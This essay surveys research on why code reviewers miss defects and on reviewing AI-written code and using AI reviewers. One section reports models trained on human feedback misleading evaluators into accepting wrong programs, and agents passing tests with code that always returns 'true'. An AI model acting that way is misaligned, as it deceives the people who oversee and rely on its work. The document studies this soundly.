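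Comparing each person's results on the two changes is more informative. Of those 25 people, 19 had found the swapped values in the small change. Ten of the 19 then missed one of the swaps in the large change, and 11 missed the other. They had just found a flaw of this type, so not knowing about it can't be why they missed these swaps.

The size or complexity of the change is a better explanation for the difference than tiredness. Tiredness might account for some of it, since the small change always came first, but people who reached this large change last found the swapped values about as often as people who reached it second.

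Reviewers may have done worse on large changes because they couldn't keep track of so much code, or because they decided it wasn't worth the effort. If the code overloaded them, the drop should have been greater for people with less working memory. Baum and colleagues tested this and found no significant difference, but the sample was small, and they left the question open. Of the 92 people who submitted at least the small review, 42 do not appear in the final sample, mostly because they gave up during one of the large reviews. Those who stayed were probably more patient than average.

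### Defects that span several parts of the code

Working memory lets people hold a few things in mind while they work with them. To measure it, Baum and colleagues had 45 of the participants memorize short series of letters while solving arithmetic problems. If understanding a change means relating its parts to each other, people with better scores should find more defects.

The correlation was only 0.05 for defects in general, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 for delocalized defects, which a reviewer can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. For all other defects it was almost exactly zero. Maya's double charge is a delocalized defect, because the loop and the two-hour limit are each fine on their own.

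Even some people with high memory scores found none of the delocalized defects. Finding these defects correlated more strongly with time spent reviewing (0.44) than with memory, and its correlation with regular reviewing practice was 0.31. Baum and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging because it means people with average memories can still review well.

The pattern is roughly what one would expect if understanding matters for some defects and not others. It does not prove that spending longer on a review helps, because conscientious reviewers may both take more time and read more carefully, and reviewers also tend to take longer once they have noticed a problem and want to describe it.

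### When reviewers answered questions about the code

The participants in this experiment also answered questions about each large change after reviewing it. In two of the comparisons, group averages ranged from 56.5 to 67.1 percent correct. Seventy developers from an outsourcing company in India later did much the same reviews in a test of checklists. They correctly answered 36 percent of the questions about one large change and 46 percent about the other. They found 7.5 percent of the defects in the first change and 2.4 percent in the second, far below the average of 35 percent in the earlier experiment.

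The group that understood less also found much less, but the groups differed in other ways. More than 70 percent of the Indian developers did not normally review code, and their employer had supplied them for the experiment, whereas most of the earlier participants had volunteered and stayed in it. Any of these differences could have lowered both scores.

The researchers tried excluding everyone who had answered no question about a change correctly, assuming that these people had not understood the change well enough to review it. They abandoned the idea partly because it removed several developers who had found defects. Evidently, a person can find a defect in a change without being able to explain the change.

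Asking a few questions is a crude test of understanding, because someone could fail it despite having understood the lines that contained the defect. Few researchers have measured both understanding and missed defects in the same people. Gonçalves and colleagues wrote in 2025 that little was known about how reviewers come to understand a change and use that understanding to give feedback.

### Files that come last

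GitHub and most other review tools list changed files in alphabetical order. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's place in the list affects what reviewers find in it. They wrote a change with five short files and put one defect in the first file and another in the last. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the list with these two files swapped. None of the participants knew in advance that the code contained defects. After removing people who didn't finish or didn't seem to try, the researchers had 106 reviewers.

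According to a comment in one file, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10 percent off, but the code checked for levels above 2, so level 2 customers got no discount. When this file came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61 percent) found the defect. When it came last, 18 of 50 (36 percent) did. Fregnan and colleagues report this as 64 percent lower odds of finding the defect. That sounds like a larger drop than it was, since the share of reviewers who found it fell by about two-fifths.

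Reviewers saw the files in a randomly assigned order, so the two groups should have been equally good at understanding code and equally familiar with this kind of mistake. The difference must come from what happened during the review. On average, the first file was visible on the reviewer's screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so people probably read the last file less closely. They may also have had less attention or memory left by then. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Screen time is also an imperfect measure of reading, because a reviewer can look at something else while a file is visible.

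Most participants did not notice the effect, and 73 percent said afterwards that the position of the discount mistake had not affected whether they found it. A reviewer who has become careless by the fifth file may therefore approve the change as confidently as one who is still careful.

The other defect was a missing "break", the instruction that tells a program to stop after handling one case in a list. Without it, the code that calculated shipping to Britain continued into the next case and doubled the price. Of those who saw this file first, 52 percent found the defect, compared with 43 percent of those who saw it last. That difference could easily be due to chance.

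Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers have to do different things to find the two defects. To find the wrong discount, a reviewer has to read the comment, work out what the code does and notice that the two don't match. One participant who missed it admitted not reading the comment carefully enough. A missing "break" is a familiar pattern that a reviewer can recognize without understanding what the program is for. One participant who found it habitually checks for "break" because they had forgotten it in their own code.

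### Flaws that reviewers do not expect

Some reviewers overlook a flaw because nothing reminds them that it could be there. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Larissa Braz and colleagues had developers review code that accepted outside data without checking it properly. An attacker can exploit this flaw, for example by typing a database command into a box meant for a name. Some developers missed the flaw at first and found it once the researchers had warned them.

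A warning of this kind is a simple way to distinguish between the possible reasons a reviewer missed a defect. If the reviewer finds the flaw after the warning, they were able to understand the code but hadn't looked closely or hadn't thought of the danger. If they still can't find it, they probably lack knowledge of the code or of that type of flaw. Follow-up questions, such as asking them to explain the flaw in a different program, could then narrow down the reason.

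Warnings might direct reviewers' attention away from everything else. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested this by showing reviewers a comment that somebody had supposedly left about a bug. They expected the comment to make reviewers look for similar bugs and overlook different ones. According to Fregnan and colleagues' summary of the results, it did not, and worked more as a reminder of bugs that developers do not usually look for.

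A reminder about double charges could have given Daniel a reason to look further, but not the understanding he needed once he found the other file.

### Reviews and later defects in real projects

Experiments with planted defects are artificial, and their participants rarely know the code. Field studies use real projects, where reviewers have months or years of experience with the code, and measure whether better-reviewed code causes fewer problems later.

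McIntosh and colleagues linked the quality of software after its release to the share of changes that people review and how actively they take part in the reviews. Kononenko and colleagues found that developers associate good reviews with reviewers who have expertise and know the code, much as Microsoft's programmers had said in the 2013 survey. Bosu and colleagues studied what makes a comment useful at Microsoft, and Czerwonka and Greiler reported that reviewers there who knew the code wrote more useful comments. Useful comments are not the same as prevented defects, but the two are probably related.

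These results are consistent with the view that understanding improves review, but they would also appear if teams that review carefully also did their other work carefully. A team with time for thorough reviews probably also has time for design, tests and documentation, so its software would have fewer defects even if its reviewers found nothing.

The bias can also run in the other direction. Suppose a company sends experienced reviewers 80 risky changes and 20 routine ones, and sends newcomers 20 risky and 80 routine. Forty percent of the risky changes contain a defect, as do 10 percent of the routine ones. The experienced reviewers catch half of the 34 defects they are sent and miss 17, while the newcomers catch a quarter of their 16 and miss 12. Counting the defects that reached customers would make the newcomers look like the safer reviewers.

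Something like this may explain a finding by Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) in *Does Order Matter?*. They examined 330,343 changes, each affecting at least two files, from 182 open-source projects, and checked whether the next change to a file was part of a bug fix. Files that later appeared in bug fixes had 17 percent higher odds of having received a comment, after allowing for the size of the change. The odds should have been lower if comments prevented defects. The researchers call this an "attention-effectiveness gap" and warn against treating comments as proof of a good review.

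The warning is sound, but the figures do not show that comments are useless. Reviewers comment more on difficult files, which also have more bugs. A file that starts with ten bugs and loses five in review will still need more fixes than a file that started with one. Measuring the effect of the comments would require knowing how many fixes the same file would have needed without them.

The study's measure of defects is also rough. A bug fix may alter a file that did not contain the bug, or repair a bug much older than the change being studied. By this measure, 57 percent of the files tracked were "buggy".

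In the same data, files in first position later appeared in bug fixes 56.7 percent of the time, and files in thirtieth position 61.5 percent. This fits the direction of the effect in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, but the overall relationship between position and later bug fixes is very weak. Alphabetical order also puts certain kinds of files, such as tests, near the end, and these may have more or fewer bugs for reasons unrelated to reviewers' attention. The experiment is better evidence that position can matter, while the field data suggest that it accounts for only a small part of the bugs in real projects.

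The two kinds of evidence conflict on the effect of change size. When a change touched two or three files, those files appeared in later bug fixes more than 60 percent of the time. The figure fell to 35 percent for changes to ten files and rose again above 59 percent for changes to more than 20. Rahman, Codabux and Roy suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. That is possible, and Maya's 20 lines did give Daniel too little. But programmers make small changes for different reasons than large ones, for instance to patch code that already breaks often. Baum and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same people on the same type of mistake in changes of different sizes.

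Reviewers seem to give each file less attention when a change is large. Each additional file lowered the odds of a comment on any particular file by 8.7 percent. At that rate, a file in a 12-file change would have 60 percent lower odds of receiving a comment than a file in a two-file change.

A company could find out whether knowing the code leads reviewers to make better approvals by randomly assigning changes to reviewers who know the code or reviewers who don't, then tracking defects for a year. Meta's trial of extra reviewers for risky changes came close to this design, but its researchers did not report later defects.

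### Checklists and other aids

If reviewers miss defects because they forget to look for them, a checklist should help. The 70 developers in India worked in three groups, with either no aid, an ordinary checklist, or a guided checklist that led them through the items step by step. For the most complex change, the ordinary checklist helped developers find more defects per hour and lowered the mental effort they reported. The guided checklist seemed to help with the small change, but for one of the large changes it was associated with finding fewer defects after the researchers controlled for other factors. It also added about half an hour to the experiment. The researchers suspect that strict instructions get in the way when a task is long.

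These results are tentative because reviewers in every group found so few defects. In the most complex change, they found on average about one defect in 40. The researchers concluded that guidance can't do much for people who don't understand the code, which seems right, although they had not set out to test it.

Tools could also put the files in a better order. Baum and colleagues had proposed placing related code together and showing information before the reader needs it. In their experiment, reviewers with the recommended order tended to find more defects per hour, but the differences were not statistically significant. They had calculated that they would need at least 60 participants and had 50. Fregnan and colleagues suggest showing the riskiest file first. Some other file would then come last, so this helps only if the tool can tell which files are risky.

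Splitting a large change is popular advice, and the results for small changes make it plausible. Tao and Kim tested a tool that divides a change with several purposes into separate parts, using 36 reviews by 18 students. Baum and colleagues cite the work as evidence that splitting can improve understanding. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, however, reviewers who had the separated changes did not report finding the code easier to understand. Neither result shows that reviewers find more defects when a change is split. Splitting can even hide a defect if two conflicting pieces of code go to different reviewers.

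Making review more enjoyable did not change its quality in an experiment described in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). Khandelwal and colleagues had 183 students each do five reviews, some of them with a tool that added elements of a game. If lack of effort were the main cause of missed defects, one might have expected some improvement, though points and rewards may not make students read more carefully.

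Eye-tracking studies suggest that how reviewers read code affects how quickly they find defects. Uwano and colleagues noticed that reviewers often scan the whole code before studying any line in detail, and that those who spent too little time on this scan took longer to find the defects. Sharif and colleagues repeated the experiment with a similar result. Neither study assigned reviewers to scan or not, so scanning may just be a habit of better programmers, but it is easy to try.

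The most promising aid for a case like Daniel's is change impact analysis, in which a tool works out what other code a change could affect. Microsoft's engineers had rated this among the most important and most difficult things to find out. Hanam and colleagues tested such a tool with 11 practitioners and students, who reviewed code faster with it and found more bugs. The study was very small, and the result needs repeating with larger groups and other programs. Still, aids rarely improve both speed and accuracy, and we would expect both to improve if reviewers had been losing time searching for connections.

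Such a tool might have shown Daniel that the payment request depends on code in another file. It would probably not have revealed the double charge. Maya didn't change any value that passes between her loop and the reference-number code. The two are connected only by timing, and a tool that traces data between pieces of code isn't designed to add up the waits.

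## Whether AI-generated code is harder to review

Daniel would have had just as much trouble spotting the double charge if an AI agent had written Maya's 20 lines. Code can be hard to understand no matter who wrote it, so AI-generated code is harder to review only if something about it adds to the difficulty. The reasons people usually give are that agents produce more code than anyone has time to read, that their code often looks right when it is wrong, and that there may be no author who can explain its intent.

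These causes need different remedies. Submitting less code gives reviewers more time for each change, but a reviewer with plenty of time can still miss a mistake in code that looks tidy. A better test might catch the mistake, but it won't explain why the agent chose to double the waits.

Reviewers themselves mention all three. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (October 2026), Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners and asked what makes an AI-authored change harder to approve than a person's. Of the 225 who answered, 158 (70 percent) described it as harder. Among those 158, 27 percent mentioned the size or number of changes, 29 percent code that looks right but isn't, and 30 percent unclear intent. The most common complaint, at 41 percent, was that AI-generated code does not reflect a project's context, such as undocumented rules and past decisions. The question presupposed that these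 changes are harder to approve, which may have raised the 70 percent.

### More code than people can read

A rough calculation shows how quickly the amount of code becomes a problem. It assumes that each programmer on a team writes 100 finished lines a day by hand, reads 300 lines an hour, and has one hour a day for reviewing. The reading pace is twice what Fagan allowed for inspection meetings, because someone reading alone can skip the discussion.

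If a colleague reads every line once, each person has 100 lines a day to read, which takes 20 minutes. If agents triple the team's output, reading fills the whole hour. At ten times the output it takes three hours and 20 minutes a day, and at 24 times it takes eight hours. A team that produces ten times as much code but still reviews for an hour can read only 30 percent of it. To read all of it in that hour, each person would have to read 1,000 lines, nearly seven times Fagan's pace.

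Hiring does not help, because a new colleague using agents adds another 1,000 lines a day along with an hour of reviewing time. Reading speed and the share of lines that need reading matter more. At Fagan's pace the reading would take twice as long, and if half the lines were in generated files that nobody needs to read, it would take half as long. The calculation also treats every line as equally hard, but Daniel's problem came from one rule in another file, not from the number of lines.

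Some teams at AI laboratories already write little or no code by hand, including the OpenAI team described earlier and Anthropic's Claude Code team, where Claude writes about 90 percent of the code. These examples are individual teams and don't show what is normal elsewhere.

Many reviewers outside these companies also have more to read. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 78 percent of respondents said they had more changes to review since AI-authored changes became common in their projects, and 58 percent reported a moderate or significant increase.

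If volume is the problem, reviewers should be giving less attention to every change, including those that people wrote. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides some evidence of this from open-source AI research and development projects on GitHub. No changes in these projects showed traces of AI use in early 2024, but 17 percent did by June 2026. Over the same period, the number of review comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of its earlier level for changes with such traces and to 46 percent for those without.

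Someone other than the author still formally reviewed about 80 percent of the changes without traces of AI, the same share as in early 2024. For changes with traces, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower. The drop in comments fits the idea that reviewers are spreading their attention more thinly. However, some changes without traces may contain undetected AI-generated code, and comments per line also fall when changes get longer for harmless reasons.

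### Code that looks right when it is wrong

An agent given Maya's task would probably have written a neat loop, sensible variable names, a passing test and a fluent description without knowing about the two-hour limit. Maya did not know about the limit either, and her change also looked fine, so this problem is not unique to AI.

Practitioners disagree about how the polish of AI-generated code affects their reviews. In the blog posts and online discussions that Agarwal and colleagues analyzed, some people wrote that clean code makes reviewers less careful and quicker to approve. Others had become more suspicious, including one developer who now reads every line "like it's a puzzle". Agarwal and colleagues therefore expect polish to make reviews shallower and skepticism to make them deeper. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the reviewer.

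In a well-known 2024 experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, using much weaker models than today's. In this method, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds they prefer. It therefore rewards answers that seem right to those people, whether or not the answers are correct.

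Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and its solutions to programming problems, before and after the model was trained on human feedback. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by about 18 percentage points, and the share of wrong reading answers by about 24. The researchers hadn't told the models to mislead anyone. Some of the faulty programs passed all the tests that the evaluators wrote for them. The programs had also become less readable, so neatness alone can't explain why people accepted them.

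More recent findings support parts of this. StrongDM's agents passed narrow tests with code that always returned "true". In the 2026 experiment with authorship labels, people accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. Agarwal and colleagues also cite later studies in which people judged code by how readable or plausible it looked, or by whether it passed tests, rather than by its correctness.

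This work suggests that the danger did not disappear with the models of 2024, but does not measure how large it is now. Wen's evaluators had a few minutes to work on an isolated problem. Professional reviewers can take longer, run the code and ask a colleague, but agents now submit changes to whole systems, where mistakes can be much harder to find. The label experiment also compared complex code with simple code rather than polished code with untidy code.

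### No author who can explain the intent

When Daniel asked why the waits doubled, Maya told him about the danger of overloading a bank. If an agent had written the code, he could have asked it, but he would have had to check its explanation. Maya could have told him why the shop wanted more attempts, but perhaps not why the agent had chosen that schedule.

Survey respondents seem to expect less from conversations about AI-authored changes. When they need to check complicated logic in a person's change, 71 percent ask the author for clarification. For an AI-authored change, 50 percent ask the person who prompted the agent. Fifteen percent of respondents said unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review of a person's change, and 29 percent said the same of an AI-authored change.

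About 34 percent of reviewers wanted AI-authored changes to come with a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change", twice the share who wanted this for human-written changes. Only about 13 percent wanted a named person to maintain the code afterwards, roughly the same as for human-written changes. Rahman and colleagues infer that reviewers want someone to accept responsibility for the particular change, and that a name alone does not reassure them.

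Records from GitHub suggest that the review conversation changes when an AI agent writes the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used word patterns to sort people's comments on code changes. In projects that received changes from both agents and people, 26 percent of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with fewer than 2 percent on people's changes. The remaining comments ranged from detailed criticism to "thanks", so the sorting can't show how much explanation anyone asked for.

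AI-generated code may also take more rounds to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds might come from missing explanations, but they might also come from poorer code or from how easy it is to ask an agent for another version.

To separate the effect of lacking an author from the other two causes, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same AI-generated change and let only one group question someone who understands it. The experiment with authorship labels varied who reviewers thought had written the code, but not whether anyone could explain it.

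### How cautious reviewers say they are

The two articles on the October 2026 survey report the same number of participants, from the same countries and with the same experience. They almost certainly describe the same people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The researchers recruited participants by email, mostly from public software projects, and on LinkedIn. Most respondents knew the subject well, and 78 percent had reviewed at least ten AI-authored changes.

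Each respondent answered similar questions about people's changes and AI-authored ones. When asked how much evidence they require for AI-authored changes, 61.1 percent said more than for people's changes, 27.6 percent said about the same and 11.3 percent said less. If part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time, 19.4 percent would block a person's change until somebody resolved the doubt, and 43.9 percent would block an AI-authored one. Another 19.8 percent would approve a person's change and note the doubt, compared with 5.5 percent for an AI-authored change.

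Respondents also wanted different assurance depending on who wrote the change. For a person's change, they most often chose tests that cover the risky behavior (41 percent). For an AI-authored change, they most often chose being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves (55 percent), and only 24 percent chose tests. Yet more of them said they run or inspect the tests when an AI wrote the code. They apparently find tests useful for investigating such a change but not sufficient for approving it, which fits the view that understanding is the bottleneck.

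*Who Pays the Review Cost?* also includes a question about changes that have passed all the automated tests. Respondents rated how likely they would be to accept eight kinds of such changes without asking for more explanation. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Kind of change | By a person | By AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
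| Additional tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring with no change in behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that does several things at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Login and security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |

The gap is largest for refactoring, where the reviewer has to believe that the program still behaves as before. Tests can confirm this only for the behavior they cover. The gap is small for security code because hardly anyone would accept such code without an explanation, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

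These differences probably overstate the effect of AI authorship. The question about people always came first, so respondents could see that the researchers were comparing the two. The AI version also emphasized human explanation more. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences as upper limits. Respondents may also describe themselves as more careful than they are when busy.

Some records of real reviews show caution toward agents' code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares changes written by agents and by people and reviewed by the same maintainers. Someone other than the author approved 35 percent of the agents' changes and 53 percent of the people's. Teams merged about 95 percent of the approved changes in both groups. In one project, an agent's proposal to delete some code stalled without approval, but the same deletion went through when a person submitted it.

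A low approval rate does not prove that reviewers read the code closely. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes earlier research in which people annotated rejected changes from AI agents by hand. Most failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or they broke the build or the tests. A reviewer can reject a change for any of these reasons without understanding it.

### What 400 reviewers did over time

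Reviewers may become less cautious as they get used to agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes on GitHub between January and July 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1 percent of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. About half of the reviewers approved more often over time, 28 percent approved less often, and the rest did not change.

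The shift looks larger when the researchers divide the reviews into ten steps of experience. Approvals rose from 27.9 percent in the first step to 42.4 percent in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Comments on particular lines fell by 22 percent, from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. The median time between the agent submitting a change and the review arriving also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of the reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half.

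Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good enough to trust. A growing backlog may have delayed their reviews and eventually led them to approve more. Or they may have fallen into the habit of approving without looking closely. The researchers think habit fits best, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

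But one would expect fewer comments whenever approvals rise. Suppose reviewers write no comments on the changes they approve and the same number on every change they don't. Between the first and last steps, the share of reviews without approval fell from 72.1 to 57.6 percent. On that assumption, comments would have fallen by 20 percent, close to the 22 percent that the researchers observed. The drop in comments therefore adds little to what the approvals already show, and it doesn't show whether reviewers were careless or saw better code.

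The researchers had no measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that the makers updated the agents during the study. They did rule out some simpler explanations. The typical change did not get smaller, and reviewers in these projects did not become more lenient toward everyone, since their approvals of people's changes fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June. Better code from agents would explain this contrast just as well as habit would, and so would better instructions, if some reviewers were running the agents themselves and learning how to use them.

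*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026) examined the wording of 10,104 comments by the same 400 reviewers. If reviewers were commenting without much thought, their comments might become vaguer or more repetitive. The paper measured the variety of the vocabulary, the amount of information in the wording, references to specific code, and signs that a comment asked for something, such as a question or the word "rename". None of the four measures declined significantly as reviewers gained experience. The comments also stayed about the same length, averaging between 16 and 20 words.

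Reviewers therefore wrote fewer comments per review, but their comments were about as informative as before. This is some evidence that they hadn't stopped paying attention altogether. They may still have read less, because someone who skims a change and happens to notice a fault can describe it precisely. The measures also don't show whether a comment is correct or concerns something important.

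The researchers did find a subtler change in the follow-up. They used a language model to convert each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared each person's earlier and later comments. The two sets differed more than they would have if the comments had been randomly shuffled. The changes varied from person to person, with no shared trend toward vagueness. People may simply have moved on to other parts of the code, since comments written around the same time often concern the same work.

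### Fewer changes without review

Agarwal and colleagues saw growing caution in open-source projects, which seems to suggest the opposite. They sampled 3,000 GitHub projects that had received changes from both agents and people, and collected the full history of 2,860. The share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to roughly 12 percent by February 2026, close to the steady rate of about 14 percent for people's changes.

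This finding may be compatible with Yu and colleagues' study of 400 reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues counted how many merged changes received any human review, while Yu and colleagues counted how often reviewers approved changes. These numbers could both rise if projects began to check more of the agents' work while individual reviewers approved it more readily. The periods also differ, and Yu and colleagues' study ended in July 2025, early in the decline that Agarwal and colleagues describe.

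Review rates also varied widely between projects. The typical project reviewed almost every merged change throughout the period, so the early figure reflects a minority of projects that merged many agents' changes unchecked. Projects that merged changes without review did so for 69 percent of agents' changes to tests, 41 percent of refactorings and 25 percent of bug fixes. The refactoring figure is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which only about a fifth of respondents were inclined to accept an AI's refactoring without further explanation. But the survey and the records cover different people, and those who merge code unread may be less likely to answer a survey about reviewing it.

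### Who counts as a reviewer

If Maya asks an agent to write the retry change and then checks the result herself, it isn't obvious whether anyone has reviewed it. She could count as a reviewer because she didn't write the code, but she also requested it and wants it accepted, which makes her more like the author. Agarwal and colleagues show that the choice between counting someone in her position as a reviewer or as the author can reverse a result. The table gives their average shares of merged changes, excluding comments by automated tools.

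| People who took part in the review | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

For people's changes, the last two rows count as independent review and add up to 48.0 percent. If the person who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer, the last three rows count for agents' changes and add up to 65.5 percent. If that person counts as the author, only the last two rows count, and the total is 25.4 percent. Depending on that choice, agents' changes get independent review much more often than people's or about half as often.

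AI reviewers create a similar difficulty. In the projects that Duma and colleagues used for their comparison, 71 percent of agents' changes and 65 percent of people's received some kind of review, but many of these reviews came only from AI systems. The rates were nearly equal for reviews that involved a person, at about 30 percent for agents' changes and 31 percent for people's. People were the only reviewers for 6 percent of agents' changes, compared with 17 percent of people's.

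*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identifies 248,641 AI-authored changes that an AI system reviewed. In more than 208,000 of them, at least one review came from the same product that had written the code. A study that counts these as reviewed will report far more oversight than one that requires review by a second person.

Neither count measures understanding. Maya might read the agent's code closely and learn exactly how the loop works, even if a researcher classes her as the author. But she still would not know that the reference number changes after two hours, and a colleague who did know might never see the code change. GitHub does not count her approval toward the required number, which at least brings in another person, though that person could again be Daniel.

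## Whether AI reviewers can replace a person's understanding

An AI reviewer could have helped with Maya's change in three ways. It could have explained the change to Daniel, including what other code depends on the payment request. It could have warned him about a possible double charge and let him decide whether the danger was real. Or it could have approved the change itself, without Daniel seeing it. These uses need different evidence, because a reviewer may still understand the code poorly after using a system that finds defects well, and a system that explains code clearly may not be safe to trust with approvals.

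### Explaining a change to a person

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590 others, conducted in July and August 2026. The most common use of AI in reviews was to understand changes, reported by 79 percent of the 996 developers who described how they use it. Interviewees asked for summaries or line-by-line walkthroughs, more often when a change was large or the code was unfamiliar.

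Explanations seem to help most when they appear beside the code. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes a test of Ivie, a tool that attaches short AI-written explanations to model-generated code. Programmers answered 90.2 percent of comprehension questions correctly with Ivie and 65.0 percent with an ordinary chatbot in their editor. They had AI help in both cases, so the test shows that the form of an explanation matters, but it did not compare either tool with careful reading.

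People who have an AI assistant don't necessarily use it to learn. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), GitHub Copilot helped participants complete tasks in existing code but did not significantly change their comprehension of that code. With Copilot, 53.3 percent scored lower on comprehension and 46.7 percent scored higher. Several participants said they used it to generate code rather than to understand it, and one complained that Copilot explained only the block it had to fix.

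*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents made people more productive but harmed their understanding. Agent users understood their programs better when the programs were shorter and had a smaller proportion of comments. The paper suggests that reviewing an agent's edits, at least in current tools, may never teach people as much as writing the code.

All these participants were producing code, not reviewing a colleague's change, so the experiments did not test whether an AI summary improves a reviewer's reading or merely replaces it. Researchers could test this by giving the same change to two groups, only one of which gets a summary. They would record which files people open, then ask about something the summary leaves out.

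*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system at Meta that tries to supply the explanation a human author would have given. It infers the purpose of a change from the programmer's conversation with the coding agent and from linked documents, then compares that purpose with what the code does. Engineers gave the stated purpose a thumbs-up 101 times out of 112. But an accurate purpose can still omit what matters. ARCTIC could have reported that Maya wanted to save orders during long outages, but her conversation would not have mentioned charging customers only once. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) also warns that the reasoning a model writes down may be invented, so an agent's own account is unreliable evidence of its reasons.

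### Finding defects for a person to judge

In March 2026 Anthropic offered customers a version of the AI reviewer it uses itself. Several agents look for bugs and check the findings, as they do on the Claude Code team. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25. A person still decides whether to approve each change.

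After Anthropic adopted the AI review system, the share of its code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16 percent to 54 percent. Engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the system's findings as incorrect. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. The engineer fixed the problem and later said they would not have caught it alone.

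However, the rise from 16 to 54 percent includes comments that the AI reviewer wrote. The total could have risen even if people had stopped commenting, so it can't show whether the human reviewers understood more than before.

Undisputed findings also don't show how many defects the system missed. Suppose it reports 60 defects in a set of changes and all 60 are real. It has missed 20 if the changes contain 80 defects, and 540 if they contain 600. Engineers would mark none of its findings incorrect in either case. To count the misses, somebody would have to plant defects beforehand or trace the ones that surface later.

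Engineers may also leave a finding unmarked because they ignored it or accepted it without checking. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 45 percent of respondents said that at least half the time they saw AI comments the code's author had not engaged with. One interviewee described comments that seem sensible but are wrong and lead people to introduce problems into working code. Engineers can also learn very little from a correct finding. Daniel, for example, could accept a suggestion to keep the reference number for six hours without learning that a payment can succeed while its reply gets lost.

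In the same survey, 54 percent of developers said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. Maddila and colleagues tested two AI reviewers on 208 changes in which people had found real problems. The older reviewer found about 3 percent of those problems and the newer one about 10 percent. These figures don't include any defects that the AI caught and people had missed. Both reviewers ran on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model.

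Maddila and colleagues also compared the subjects of comments. Security accounted for 19 percent of people's comments and 2 percent of the AI's, while good practice and standards accounted for 7 percent of people's and 31 percent of the AI's. But the human sample included only comments that had led to changes in the code, while the AI sample also included comments that had not. Among the AI comments that code authors had acted on, the subjects were much the same as in the human sample. The AI could evidently write useful comments, but it wrote many others too.

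### How many suggestions authors adopt

In open-source projects, too, code authors turn down most of the edits AI reviewers suggest. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 GitHub projects from 2022 to November 2025. Code authors adopted 16.6 percent of the edits that AI agents suggested and 56.5 percent of those that people suggested.

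AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions, compared with 25,673 from people. Code authors adopted similar numbers from each, about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. That left some 73,000 AI suggestions that nobody adopted, compared with about 11,000 from people.

Suggestions that are not adopted are not always wrong. In a sample of 383 unadopted suggestions from AI agents, 28.7 percent were incorrect. In another 24.0 percent of cases, someone fixed the code differently, so the comment may have been useful. A further 16.4 percent were unnecessary or concerned something the code's author had already handled.

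Zhong and colleagues sorted the opening comment of each conversation into the categories that Bacchelli and Bird had used at Microsoft. More than 95 percent of the AI agents' comments were about defects or code improvements. Human reviewers also asked questions to understand the change. These questions made up 31 percent of their comments on human-written code and 17 percent of their comments on code written by agents. Another 4 to 6 percent of their comments passed on knowledge, for instance by pointing the author to a file that showed how the project handles releases.

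An AI reviewer may ask fewer questions because it can look up some of the answers. But Daniel learned that a recovering bank can be overloaded by asking why the waits doubled. He would not have learned this if an AI reviewer had worked it out and said nothing.

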